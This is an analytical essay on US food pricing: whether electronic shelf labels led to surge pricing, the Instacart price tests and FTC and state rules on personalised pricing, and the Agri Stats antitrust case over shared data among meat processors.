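In *Electronic shelf labels have not led to surge pricing in US grocery retail* (2025), Robert Bray, Robert Evan Sanders and Ioannis Stamatopoulos looked for price rises in response to demand, using about 180 million price observations from 2019 to 2024. The data came from 114 stores in four states, which installed electronic shelf labels between October 2022 and mid-2024, according to UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* (2025). They don't name the chain, but it sounds like Schnucks, a grocer based in St. Louis, according to Coupons in the News (2025).

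The researchers counted a price rise as a surge if the price came back down within seven days, as when a tub of ice cream goes from $5 to $6 on a hot Saturday and back to $5 on Monday. Stamatopoulos explained in Packaging Insights' *Electronic shelf labels support consumers, debunking surge pricing claims, finds study* that they didn't count a price that returned to normal after a promotion, or a discount that shrank but still left the price below the regular one.

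Before stores installed electronic shelf labels, 0.005 percent of products had a price surge on a given day. Afterwards the share was 0.0006 percentage points higher. (The university's press release mistakenly gives the new share as 0.0006 percent.) In a store with 40,000 products, that means two surges a day before the labels and about 2.2 after. Coupons in the News reports that about 4.5 percent of prices change on an average day, which would be about 1,800 in the same store. The labels hardly affected that figure either, and discounts became slightly more common.

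Surge pricing at this chain was too rare to matter to household budgets. If products cost 20 percent more during a surge and households bought them as often as other products, surges after the labels arrived would add about seven cents a year to the average household's $6,491 grocery bill.

### Price rises that the study doesn't count

A one percent increase in every price would cost the same household $65 a year, and the study wouldn't count it as a surge because the prices wouldn't come back down. The press release says the labels are "not leading to higher prices at checkout", but a count of surges isn't enough to support that claim. The release does offer some evidence on regular prices, which it says tended to follow wholesale costs and competitors' prices.

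A chain could also charge more at busy times without a surge by this definition. For example, a store might sell a case of soda at a regular price of $5 but offer it for $4 from Monday to Thursday. Weekend shoppers would pay 25 percent more, but the researchers would treat the increase as the end of a promotion because $5 is the regular price. Excluding such cases is reasonable, since otherwise the end of every sale would count as a surge. The researchers also report that most short-term price changes come from promotions that manufacturers plan long in advance. Still, a store could follow demand by choosing when to offer discounts.

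The chain changed prices in all its stores together, not in response to local weather or crowds. This is further evidence against surges, but it makes the comparison between stores with and without labels less informative. A chain that wants the same prices everywhere can't start changing them by the hour until nearly all its stores have labels, because workers in the remaining stores would still have to swap paper tags. The last stores in the study got labels in mid-2024 and the data end that year, so the researchers observed the chain with labels in all its stores for only a few months. The 21 months of follow-up that Stamatopoulos mentions must refer to the stores that got labels first.

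The data also can't cover every product in every store on every day. The 180 million observations average fewer than 900 per store per day over 114 stores and five years, and a supermarket sells tens of thousands of products. If the data left out the products whose prices a store would be most likely to raise when demand rises, such as bottled water and ice cream, the count would be too low.

Stamatopoulos told Packaging Insights that studies of larger chains, such as Walmart or Kroger, could test whether the result holds more widely. The study doesn't cover online prices, which grocers could change by the minute long before they had electronic labels.

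### How margins rose without surges

Electronic shelf labels can make a grocer more profitable without raising prices when demand rises. Stamatopoulos, Bassamboo and Moreno (2021), in *The Effects of Menu Costs on Retail Performance*, studied an international grocery retailer that installed them in 2015. Its gross margins, the share of sales left after paying suppliers, rose substantially. That gain doesn't include money saved on changing price tags, because gross margin is calculated before wages. The shops sold more units at a lower price per unit, and most of the gain came from products with a short shelf life.

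For example, a shop might buy 100 packs of salad for $2 each, sell 70 at $4 and throw away the other 30. With electronic shelf labels, it can cut the price to $2 in the evening. Ten of the 70 shoppers now wait for the lower price, and 20 people who wouldn't have bought a pack before now buy one.

The ten shoppers who wait are the ones who watch prices, so the remaining morning shoppers react less to a price increase. Before the labels, charging $4.20 would have reduced sales from 70 packs to 66 and lowered the shop's takings. Now only two of the 60 morning shoppers would switch to the evening at that price, so charging it raises the shop's takings.

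| | One price | Evening markdown | Markdown and higher morning price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning price | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.20 |
| Packs sold in the morning | 70 | 60 | 58 |
| Packs sold for $2 in the evening | 0 | 30 | 32 |
| Average price per pack | $4.00 | $3.33 | $3.42 |
| Sales | $280 | $300 | $308 |
| Gross margin | 29% | 33% | 35% |

With the markdown, the shop sells more packs at a lower average price and earns a higher margin, as the international grocer did. This is true even when the shop also raises its morning price. The 2021 results therefore show that shoppers as a group paid less per item, but they do not show that people who buy their salad in the morning paid less.

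Stamatopoulos's evidence that European grocers use the labels for markdowns, not surges, includes a study of two chains, conducted with Naveed Chehrazi and Sanders. *Digital Labels Can Help Grocers Waste Less Food*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that one of the chains, in Britain, put labels on 940 perishable products. Prices there changed 54 percent more often than before. In the other chain's pilot, which combined the labels with barcodes that hold more information, prices changed 853 percent more often. So labels can lead to many more price changes, at least for fresh food that is about to spoil. We can learn little from these pilots about products that keep for months, such as bottled water, because shops don't need to clear them by the evening.

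### Busy days and the best price

More customers don't by themselves make a higher price more profitable, because the best markup depends on elasticity, which measures how strongly shoppers react to price. Suppose eggs cost a shop $3 and earn it the most profit at $4. If twice as many people want them before a holiday but react to price as they did before, the best price is still $4, as long as the shop can order enough eggs. If shoppers compare egg prices more carefully that week and the elasticity goes from −4 to −5, the best price falls to $3.75.

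Supermarkets sometimes lower prices when demand rises. *Price and Quantity Trajectories* (2012) describes research that found that prices of seasonal goods fall when demand peaks. After that research, Chevalier and colleagues found consistent results at a Chicago-area chain, but they warned that the low prices themselves could explain part of the rise in sales. Schnucks' former chief information officer, Bob Hardester, told Grocery Dive in 2023 that electronic shelf labels would let his stores offer specials during rush hours.

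Surge pricing makes more sense when a shop can't restock or its customers can't go elsewhere. A storm can leave every shopper with nowhere else to go, like the egg shop's customers without cars, for whom the shop's best price was $6. Ride-hailing companies can argue that higher fares bring out more drivers, but a higher price for water won't put more on the shelf before a storm. Some places limit such increases by law. When the pandemic began in March 2020, emergency rules against price gouging froze prices at the Midwestern grocer whose price experiment is described below.

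Shoppers also choose a store for everything they buy there, so a surge in the price of one product is risky. Suppose 100 customers each buy a case of water on a hot day and the store charges $2 extra per case, which brings in an extra $200. The average household spends about $125 a week on groceries. If the store keeps a fifth of that after paying suppliers, each regular customer is worth $25 a week. The store loses the extra $200 if one of those 100 customers shops elsewhere for eight weeks. The risk is much lower if the increase is too small for anyone to notice or if customers have no other store to go to.

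Restaurants that deliver have a stronger reason than supermarkets to change prices with demand, because a kitchen can only cook so many meals an hour. *Dynamic Pricing and Demand Volatility* studies a large Nordic restaurant chain that introduced a demand-based pricing algorithm in three stages, in September 2020, June 2021 and November 2021. The study matches restaurants that got the algorithm early with similar ones that got it later. Traffic on the chain's website increased substantially after the change, and more so on quiet days of the week, which suggests that customers had started to look for low prices. If supermarkets changed prices often, their customers might do the same, which would make it harder to charge them more.

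Customers may also refuse to accept higher prices at busy times. In 2024 the American burger chain Wendy's had to deny that it would introduce them, and said some media reports had misconstrued its plans (Fortune, 2024).

### An experiment with grocery prices

Stamatopoulos's other argument against surge pricing is that grocers don't know how customers respond to price changes. *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) provides unusually good evidence for this. It uses an experiment that a Midwestern grocer ran with the pricing company Eversight from July 2019 to March 2020. The experiment covered 409 products, including cheese, pasta, candy and facial tissues, in 82 stores. Each week Eversight either left a product's price in a store unchanged or multiplied it by a random number, usually between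 0.8 and 1.2. Over 35 weeks this produced 389,890 random prices. Another 34 stores priced as usual.

The researchers then estimated elasticities in both groups of stores, before and during the experiment.

| | 82 test stores | 34 control stores |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | −2.05 (ordinary prices) | −1.63 (ordinary prices) |
| During the experiment | −0.34 (random prices) | −1.97 (ordinary prices) |

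In ordinary sales records, a 10 percent price increase appears to reduce sales by about a fifth, but when prices changed at random, the same increase reduced sales by only 3 or 4 percent.

Ordinary sales records can mislead when price changes coincide with changes in demand, as when a landlord raises rents every summer. Before the experiment, 93 percent of the grocer's price changes were temporary promotions, and a discount in a week when many people would have bought the product anyway looks more effective than it was. After Bray and colleagues allowed for promotions, the estimates from ordinary records shrank to between −1.0 and −1.2, while the experimental estimate was −0.32. They also tried the usual statistical remedies, such as using only price changes that followed changes in wholesale prices, but none eliminated the difference.

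An elasticity of −0.34 is hard to reconcile with grocers' low profits. It implies that a 20 percent price increase would reduce the number of items a store sells by only about 7 percent, so revenue would rise by roughly 12 percent. Lars Roemheld, who reviewed *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* for The Unjournal, calculates that this could lift a grocer's net profit from 2 or 3 percent of sales to 13 or 15 percent. He doubts that grocers have missed this opportunity. He suggests that staff may not have posted all the random prices, that shoppers may not have noticed price cuts without a sale sign, or that popular discounted products may have sold out. A second, anonymous reviewer argues that the standard method wrongly assumes the same elasticity at every price, which could explain part of the gap between the observational and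 experimental estimates. The researchers have since revised the paper and changed "cannot reproduce" in its title to "does not reproduce".

Roemheld also suggests that customers had no reason to change stores, because the random price changes went up about as often as down and a whole basket cost roughly the same as before. This seems to me the most plausible explanation of why grocers don't simply raise prices. The researchers found no larger response to prices that lasted longer, but even a long experiment of this kind would not show how many customers leave when a store raises most of its prices at once. A grocer worried about losing customers can sensibly charge less than the short-term elasticity suggests.

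Software that sets grocery prices needs these elasticities. If a pack of pasta costs the store $1, a program that estimates an elasticity of −2 from ordinary sales records will recommend a price of $2. A program that uses the experiment's −0.34 will calculate that every increase adds to profit, and will raise the price up to the manager's limit. Roemheld puts the gross margins of a grocer like Kroger at 20 to 25 percent, which would mean a price of $1.25 to $1.33. Either program would therefore raise prices a lot if it priced each product separately and ignored the customers the store might lose.

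The errors in ordinary sales records can also keep prices down. A store that trusts an elasticity of −2 expects a 10 percent discount to sell about a fifth more pasta. If the experiment is right, the discount sells only 3 or 4 percent more, and a store that knew this would offer fewer discounts. *Caveat Venditor*, a summary for retailers by the Marketing Science Institute, recommends experiments because they can help stores account for lost customers and for the other things people buy. Grocers' ignorance of how customers respond to prices is therefore a weak long-term protection for shoppers.

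The Midwestern grocer's experiment also included a test of pricing software. From September 2019, the grocer chose 50 of the 82 stores at random, separately for each type of product, and charged the prices there that Eversight expected to earn the most. Bray and colleagues left these prices out of their analysis because they didn't know how Eversight had calculated them. Comparing them with the grocer's usual prices would show whether the software recommended higher prices.

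### What Walmart and Kroger say

Both of the big American chains that are installing labels deny using them for surge pricing. Walmart's position has become firmer during 2026. In June its American chief operating officer, Kieran Shanahan, said that the company doesn't price by situation as a policy, but that he was "loath to say never" (Modern Retail, *'It's not our approach'*, 2026). In September its chief executive, John Furner, promised that Walmart doesn't charge different prices by time of day "and we won't" (D'Innocenzio, *Walmart says it's not using personal information to set prices*, 2026). He ruled out higher prices on hot afternoons and during a sudden rush for a product.

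Walmart's promise doesn't cover the general level of its prices, and Furner noted that they sometimes rise when products cost more to buy or transport. Shanahan told reporters that headquarters sets the prices and that store managers can lower them for a few weeks to match a local competitor.

Kroger told the senators that it "does not and has never engaged in surge pricing", the Miami Herald reports. Its staff used to change 1.3 billion paper tags a year in 2,700 stores, or about 1,300 per store per day, according to WOSU's *Kroger says new electronic price tags are more accurate and efficient* (2026). Avoiding that work is reason enough to buy electronic labels, even without a plan for surge pricing. A spokesman said the labels should eventually mark down food automatically as it nears its sell-by date.

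These are companies' own statements, but they are easier to check than a landlord's. Anyone can photograph a shelf at noon and again at six, so a chain that raised prices every evening would soon be caught. Asa Farquhar of the software company Relex Solutions told Durbin and D'Innocenzio that changing prices throughout the day is "exceedingly rare" in grocery stores.

The law wouldn't necessarily stop a chain that changed its mind. Maryland's ban on "dynamic pricing" of groceries, which was due to take effect in October 2026, defines the term as using personal data to set a price for a specific consumer, Modern Retail reports. Grocers there may still change their prices several times a day, so a store could raise the price of ice cream on a hot afternoon as long as it charged everyone the same.

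## Whether shoppers pay different prices for the same food

Online grocery prices are harder to check than shelf prices because many shoppers have to look up the same products at the same moment. Three American organizations arranged this on Instacart in September 2025: Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative, and the nonprofit news organization More Perfect Union. Instacart handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024.

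### Five tests of the same basket

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes tests at two Target stores and three Safeway stores in Seattle; Washington, D.C.; Saint Paul, Minnesota; and North Canton, Ohio. In four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. They took screenshots of the prices but bought nothing. In the fifth, volunteers met in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C. The results were similar to those of the other tests, so the shopper's location probably doesn't explain the differences in price.

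The researchers received prices from 437 people but analysed only 193 of the submissions, 179 from the video calls and 14 from the conference room. Many of the others lacked screenshots, or showed the wrong size of cereal or the wrong Target. BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* gives the number of volunteers as 437, and Fortune (2025) as about 200.

About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. The researchers put the average gap between the totals for a whole basket at about 7 percent, though the totals they published give an average of 6.3 percent.

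| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Second Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

If the same people had seen the highest price on every item, the gap between baskets would have been nearly 10 percent. The actual gap was smaller because high and low prices partly cancelled out. For example, one shopper with the lowest total in Seattle saw the highest price for peanut butter and carrots.

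The shares of shoppers who saw each price are rough estimates, because each video call had about 45 volunteers and 8 percent of a group that size is three or four people. But two screenshots taken at the same moment are enough to prove that a product had two prices. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

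### The $1,200 figure

Groundwork Collaborative multiplied the 7 percent gap by $17,424, Instacart's estimate of a four-person household's yearly grocery spending, and got about $1,200. Consumer Reports (2025) called this a "swing", but Fortune reported that Instacart's pricing could cost shoppers an extra $1,200 a year. In Groundwork Collaborative's *New Report Exposes Instacart's Hidden Price Games* (2025), Owens said the experiments were costing households "as much as $1200 a year".

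The figure is correctly called a "swing" because it is the difference between the bills of a family that sees the highest total on every order and a family that sees the lowest. It is not an increase in the average bill.

If Instacart assigned prices at random and often, few families would consistently get the highest or lowest prices. Suppose a family spends $335 a week, or about $17,424 a year, and each week's total falls anywhere within a range 7 percent wide, or about $23. High and low weeks would mostly cancel out, and 19 out of 20 such families would end the year within about $100 of the average. If Instacart instead kept the family in one price group all year, the worst group would cost it about $610 more than the middle of the range. Instacart described its tests as short-term, which is closer to frequent random assignment.

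The $17,424 is also high for most households. The average American household spends $6,491 a year on groceries, and 7 percent of that is $454. The swing affects only groceries bought through Instacart.

The study can't show whether the tests raised the average bill, because the researchers didn't know what Instacart would have charged without them. Instacart said that most customers see the standard price. If so, the standard price of a box of Wheat Thins at the Seattle Safeway was $4.89, which 62 percent of the volunteers saw. The others saw $4.69, $4.31 or $3.99, which makes the average about $4.73. In that case the test lowered the average price by 3 percent. But if the standard price was $4.69, the test raised the average slightly.

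In *Same Cart Different Price*, slides for a United Nations working group, Gardner and Gedye (2026) dispute Instacart's claim by citing the finding that 92 percent of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. That figure comes from the Seattle basket, and in Saint Paul about a quarter of volunteers saw the lowest total. The 92 percent figure is also consistent with Instacart's claim, because a store that gives 8 percent of its customers a discount charges the other 92 percent the standard price.

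### Instacart's explanation

Instacart said it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data. It said the ten retailers that ran these tests on its platform already added a markup to their prices there, and that retailers set and control their own prices.

Target's case doesn't fit this account. Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added an amount to cover its own costs, and had been testing how much to add. So in two of the five stores, Instacart itself was testing how large a surcharge customers would accept.

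The results support Instacart's claim about personal data. The researchers compared prices by shoppers' age, race, gender and income, and, for the Target tests, by how often they had used Instacart. The differences were small and could easily be due to chance. But the study had only 193 volunteers, who weren't representative of Americans, so it could have missed a modest effect. Some volunteers had just opened their accounts, so Instacart had no purchase history to use for them.

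Gardner and Gedye point out that patents held by Instacart and its pricing subsidiary, Eversight, describe grouping customers by purchase history, age, gender and income. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open. The patents give regulators a reason to look at Instacart's records, but they don't show that the company used these methods.

The volunteers also found that shoppers charged the same price could be shown different discounts. At the Seattle Safeway, everyone saw a box of saltine crackers for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69. Nobody paid more per box as a result, although some people might buy more boxes because they think they are getting a bargain.

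On December 22, 2025, less than two weeks after the investigation came out, Instacart ended the price tests. It promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that Instacart still lets retailers and food brands test promotions and discounts. This is a large exception, because a store that charges everyone $5 and gives a random half of its customers a $1 coupon learns much the same as one that charges half of them $5 and the other half $4.

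### Prices after a test

When a store tests prices by raising and lowering them at random, the average bill changes little during the test. The larger risk to shoppers is that the store will afterwards charge everyone the price that earned the most.

Suppose a store pays $3.50 for a box of crackers and sells 100 boxes a week at $4.69, for a profit of $119. It tests $4.89. If it sells two fewer boxes, it earns about $136 and has a good reason to charge everyone $4.89. The higher price is more profitable as long as the store loses no more than 14 sales. If it loses 20, it earns $111 and should go back to $4.69.

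Customers would have to react very strongly for the store to lose that many sales. In the Midwestern grocer's experiment, which Eversight ran before Instacart bought the company in 2022, the store would have lost only one or two sales in a hundred after a price increase of this size. If other stores got similar results and acted on them, they would raise most of the prices they tested. After the experiment on its subscription prices, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price for everyone.

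Price tests can also lead to lower prices. Instacart said they help retailers learn what matters most to consumers, and its chief executive told investors in 2024 that the software shows which categories customers are more price-sensitive in. A grocer with that information might cut the price of milk, which people compare between stores, and raise the price of spices, which they don't. Whether the total bill rises depends on how much of each people buy.

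Instacart advertised that Eversight could increase a grocery store's sales by 1 to 3 percent. If all of that came from higher prices on the same goods, the average household would pay $65 to $195 more a year for groceries. This is an upper limit on the advertised effect, because some of the growth presumably came from selling more. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) quote a more modest-sounding claim, apparently also Instacart's, of "millions of dollars in annual incremental sales" at major grocery partners. For a chain with $10 billion in sales, a $10 million gain would be an increase of only 0.1 percent.

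Neither claim shows what happened to prices. The retailers that ran the tests know which prices they kept, but nobody appears to have published that information. Instacart's decision to stop testing didn't require retailers to reverse any increases they had already made.

### What the Federal Trade Commission learned

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began studying personalised pricing before the Instacart investigation. In July 2024 it ordered eight companies that sell pricing tools or advice to explain how their products use personal data. It used its Section 6(b) power, which lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

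FTC staff (2025) published their first findings in January 2025, using documents from six of the companies, including the consultancy McKinsey, the payment company Mastercard and the pricing software company Revionics. The six companies had at least 250 clients in total, among them grocery stores and large regional grocers. These clients don't necessarily charge individual prices, because the tools range from programs that use total sales of eggs to set one price for a group of stores to programs that decide which customers get a promotion. Some of the companies objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices.

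The most alarming examples in the staff's summary are hypothetical illustrations of what the tools could do. In one, a retailer notices that a customer has chosen fast delivery for infant formula and infers that the customer is a rushed parent who may care less about price. In another, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy anyway, and sends discount codes to people who might stop coming.

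Several companies told the FTC that their tools increased clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent, and several claimed margin gains of 1 to 4 percent. These are sellers' claims about their own products, and the FTC staff wrote that they were still studying the effects on prices. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected to publishing before the staff had established those effects. He later became chairman and closed the study.

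In October 2026, the FTC said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the 2024 study (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Ferguson had an interest in belittling a study he had shut down, but the criticism is largely fair because the FTC had questioned the companies that sell pricing tools, not the shops that use them. On October 28, the FTC (2026) announced a new study in which it questions sellers, including Instacart, DoorDash, Walmart and Target. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond, so no answers were due before December 12, 2026.

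DoorDash announced plans to buy Instacart for about $17 billion, according to Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up*. If the deal goes through, households that depend on delivery will have one fewer company to choose from, which would make it easier to charge them more.

As of December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have found that a food seller used personal data to charge one customer more than another. Groundwork Collaborative's *Statement From Groundwork's Lindsay Owens on FTC's Personalized Pricing Inquiry* (2026) accuses Walmart of building infrastructure that "could allow" personalised pricing, but not of using it. Walmart denies using personal information to set prices.

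There is better evidence that companies use personal data for discounts on food. Instacart acknowledged that food brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour when they decide on promotions. Consumer Reports has investigated Kroger's personalised coupons. Instacart also sells stores the Caper Cart, a shopping cart with a screen that can display offers based on a customer's location in the shop and past purchases, so different customers can see different discounts.

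### What the laws cover

New York was the first state to regulate these prices, with a disclosure rule that took effect in November 2025. Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have since limited the use of shoppers' personal data to set prices, according to the Associated Press's *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools* (2026). The table compares these laws with the federal proposals.

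| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | In force since November 2025 | Sellers must disclose that an algorithm used personal data to set a price |
| Maryland | Due to take effect in October 2026 | Bans using personal data to set a grocery price for a specific consumer |
| New Jersey, Fair Price Protection Act | Enacted in July 2026 | Bans grocery prices based on personal data, whether collected online or in stores |
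| Connecticut | Enacted by October 2026 | Restricts using shoppers' personal data to determine what they pay |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed in August 2026 | Treats undisclosed personalised prices as probably unfair or deceptive |
| Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act | Bill introduced in July 2025 | Would ban automated systems that set individual prices from personal data |
| One Fair Price Act | Bill introduced in December 2025 | Would ban using personal data to set individual prices |

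New York allows personalised prices but requires sellers to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative doubts that this helps shoppers much, because the notice doesn't include which data the seller used or whether the price went up or down. Shoppers who see the notice could at least compare prices elsewhere. In January 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked Instacart about its agreements with 14 retailers and food brands, and complained that the company had hidden its pricing disclosures behind fine print.

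New Jersey's ban also covers data from sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in shops, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). A law limited to online data would not cover a store that recognised customers by their faces.

All of these measures apply only to pricing that uses personal data. If Instacart's account is correct, its tests used none, so neither the state laws nor the two bills in Congress would have stopped them. The only large investigation of different prices for the same food therefore documented a practice that lawmakers have mostly not addressed. A retailer could start such tests again now, and could also run them by charging different shelf prices at different stores, as the Midwestern grocer did.

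The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes the extent of personalised pricing as "not well understood" and its effects on consumers as "unclear". The FTC says Congress hasn't given it the authority to ban the practice outright. It would instead use its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, and expects sellers to disclose that a price is personalised, the basis for it and the types of data used. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), the commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, which were due by September 18, 2026.

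The FTC bases its argument on shoppers' reasonable expectation that everyone sees the same price for the same product in the same place at the same time. That argument applies equally to random price tests, though the FTC's definition of personalised pricing doesn't cover them. The agency could still use its general power against tests that mislead people. Groundwork Collaborative suggests it could start with the saltine crackers, because a crossed-out price that the store never charged may be deceptive even if no one used personal data to set it.

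Discounts are the hardest case for lawmakers because a personalised coupon can either help a household on a tight budget or disguise a higher shelf price. Representative Greg Casar's July 2025 bill exempts loyalty programmes and other broad-based discounts. Its effect on food prices would depend on whether a coupon sent to selected loyalty programme members counts as broad-based.

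## Whether food producers coordinate through shared data services

A grocer's prices depend largely on what its suppliers charge. A small number of companies process most American chicken, pork and turkey, and for years most of them sent their business records to the same data company, Agri Stats of Fort Wayne, Indiana. Agri Stats is the closest equivalent in food to a rent-software vendor shared by landlords, such as RealPage, whose programs calculate a rent for each apartment. But Agri Stats showed each processor how its prices compared with its competitors', and people rather than an algorithm set the prices. The case therefore tests whether shared data alone weakens competition.

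### How the reports worked

The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in September 2023, and six states joined the suit. According to the amended complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), a specialist spent two to three weeks connecting each new client's accounts to Agri Stats' system. Agri Stats then received details of every sale, including the customer, price and quantity, as well as wages, feed costs and the number of breeding birds. Its staff audited the figures, so a processor couldn't hide a price cut. Processors had to supply complete data for all their plants to get the reports.

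The weekly sales report sorted products into narrow categories, such as boneless chicken breast of a certain weight and packaging. For each product, it compared the processor's price with the national average and with the average of the top quarter of prices, and ranked the processor among the sellers. It also estimated how much more the processor would earn at those higher prices. The prices were 6 to 13 days old, according to the Justice Department, and some categories had only two sellers. Monthly reports covered each plant's costs and output. Agri Stats left out the names of the plants but usually listed the participating companies.

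The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Agri Stats' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) puts Agri Stats subscribers' share at over 95 percent of chicken from 2007 to 2021, and at more than 80 percent of both pork slaughter capacity and turkey in the years before the pork and turkey reports stopped.

Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to supermarkets and restaurants. A processor whose price was fifth-highest out of six knew that a buyer who rejected an increase would find few cheaper offers, but the buyer didn't. Agri Stats' consultants also went through the reports with processors and suggested products whose prices they might raise. One consultant often advised several competitors. An executive at Smithfield, a pork company, summed up the advice as "Just raise your price."

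### How a ranking can raise prices

Suppose six processors sell equal amounts of chicken breast at $3.00, $3.10, $3.20, $3.30, $3.40 and $3.50 a pound. The average is $3.25. If all six move their prices to the average, it stays at $3.25. If the three cheapest raise their prices to the average and nobody cuts, it rises to about $3.33. Four processors will then be below the average in next week's report, and if those below it keep raising their prices to match, prices will creep towards $3.50. The same data can lead to either result, so it matters whether processors used the reports to cut prices as readily as to raise them.

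Fast reports can also discourage price cuts. Suppose a price cut earns a processor an extra $100,000 a week until its rivals match it, and then costs it $10,000 a week because everyone's price is lower. If the rivals take 12 weeks to notice, the processor is $800,000 better off after a year. If they notice in two weeks, it is $300,000 worse off. This can happen without any agreement among processors. The Justice Department calls the ability to see rivals' decisions "market observability", and told a court in the pork litigation that information sharing alone can break antitrust law (Justice Department (2024)).

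Agri Stats' reports were an imperfect way to detect a rival's price cuts, because a cut by one of eight sellers moves the national average only slightly. If an average covers only two sellers, a processor that knows both companies' volumes can use its own sales to calculate the other's price.

Sharing data can also lower costs. A processor that learns its plants use more labour than its competitors' can try to catch up. *Tyson, Other Pork Producers Lose Bid to Knock Out Price-Fixing Class Actions*, published by Pork Business, reports that Tyson said it used Agri Stats for this. But a processor doesn't need competitors' recent selling prices to run a plant better.

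### Prices after the reports stopped

Agri Stats suspended its turkey reports and most of its American pork reports in 2019, after meat buyers sued, but continued its chicken reports. It ran a separate bacon programme from 2011 to 2018. Marc Rysman, a Boston University economist working for the government, estimated how prices changed when the programmes started or stopped. The Justice Department published his results in May 2026.

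| Product | Change in reporting | Estimated change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Pork | Stopped in 2019 | Fell by up to 14.7% |
| Turkey | Stopped in 2019 | Fell by up to 13.6% |
| Bacon | Began in 2011 | Rose by more than 20% |
| Bacon | Ended in 2018 | Fell by about 8.6% |

These effects are large, since a price that falls by 14.7 percent was about 17 percent above its new level. The cost to one household would still be small. If a family spends $200 a year on pork and half of that goes to the processor, the full reduction would save it about $15 a year.

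Rysman used a before-and-after regression, which compares prices in the two periods after controlling for other factors that affect them. The department doesn't list those factors in its settlement statement. They matter a great deal because feed was unusually expensive around 2012, when drought ruined much of the American corn crop. If the regression didn't fully account for feed costs, meat would look cheaper after 2019 for reasons unrelated to Agri Stats. Other events would bias the estimate in the opposite direction because they raised prices after the reports stopped. A pig disease in China increased demand for American pork in 2019, and the pandemic closed slaughterhouses in 2020.

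Chicken would make a useful comparison because Agri Stats continued to report on it. Feed costs and changes in how much meat people buy affect all three meats, so a fall in pork prices relative to chicken prices would be more convincing than a fall in pork prices alone.

A more serious problem is that the reports stopped because buyers had accused the processors of fixing prices. Companies sued for price fixing have good reason to compete harder, or at least to stop talking to each other, whether or not they still receive reports. The regression can't separate the effect of ending the reports from the effect of the lawsuits. The bacon programme helps a little, because no lawsuit explains why prices rose when it began in 2011. But a rise of 20 percent followed by a fall of 8.6 percent leaves bacon almost 10 percent more expensive than it would have been without the programme. Either the processors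 kept charging more after it ended, or something else caused part of the rise.

The 14.7 and 13.6 percent figures are also the highest of several estimates. The parties settled before Agri Stats' lawyers could cross-examine Rysman in front of a judge or jury, and outsiders can't repeat his work without the processors' confidential data. His estimates are the best public evidence that sharing data raised meat prices, but they are too weak to establish by how much.

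For chicken, Rysman couldn't compare prices before and after, so he looked at how processors responded to the reports. He compared the ten products with the most to gain from a price increase with the ten with the least. Over the next month or two, processors were nearly twice as likely to raise the price of an underpriced product as to cut the price of an overpriced one. This matches the example in which nobody cuts. But general inflation also produces more increases than cuts, so the result depends on how well the regression removed inflation's effect. Agri Stats objected that the analysis doesn't show whether its reports raised chicken prices overall. The objection seems right, although the government's lawyers replied that the law doesn't require them to show this.

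### Why judges disagreed

Judges have reached different conclusions about similar reports. In 2023 a federal judge in Chicago granted Agri Stats summary judgment, a win without a trial, in the chicken buyers' case (*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, N.D. Ill.). The judge found that the data weren't current enough and that there was "scant evidence" that producers had used them to harm competition. In the pork case, Judge John Tunheim of Minnesota ruled in 2025 that a jury should decide. The pork buyers had evidence that processors tried to identify the companies behind the anonymous figures and succeeded about 60 percent of the time.

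In July 2026 another Chicago judge, Sunil Harjani, rejected the turkey buyers' claim about the reports. He wrote in *In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) that the buyers' experts had explained how a processor could work out a competitor's price, but that the buyers had no evidence that any of the five producers before him had used those calculations to do so. He also noted that the buyers spent only five pages of a sixty-page brief on this claim and never explained how their regressions applied to it. His ruling is therefore weak evidence that the reports were harmless.

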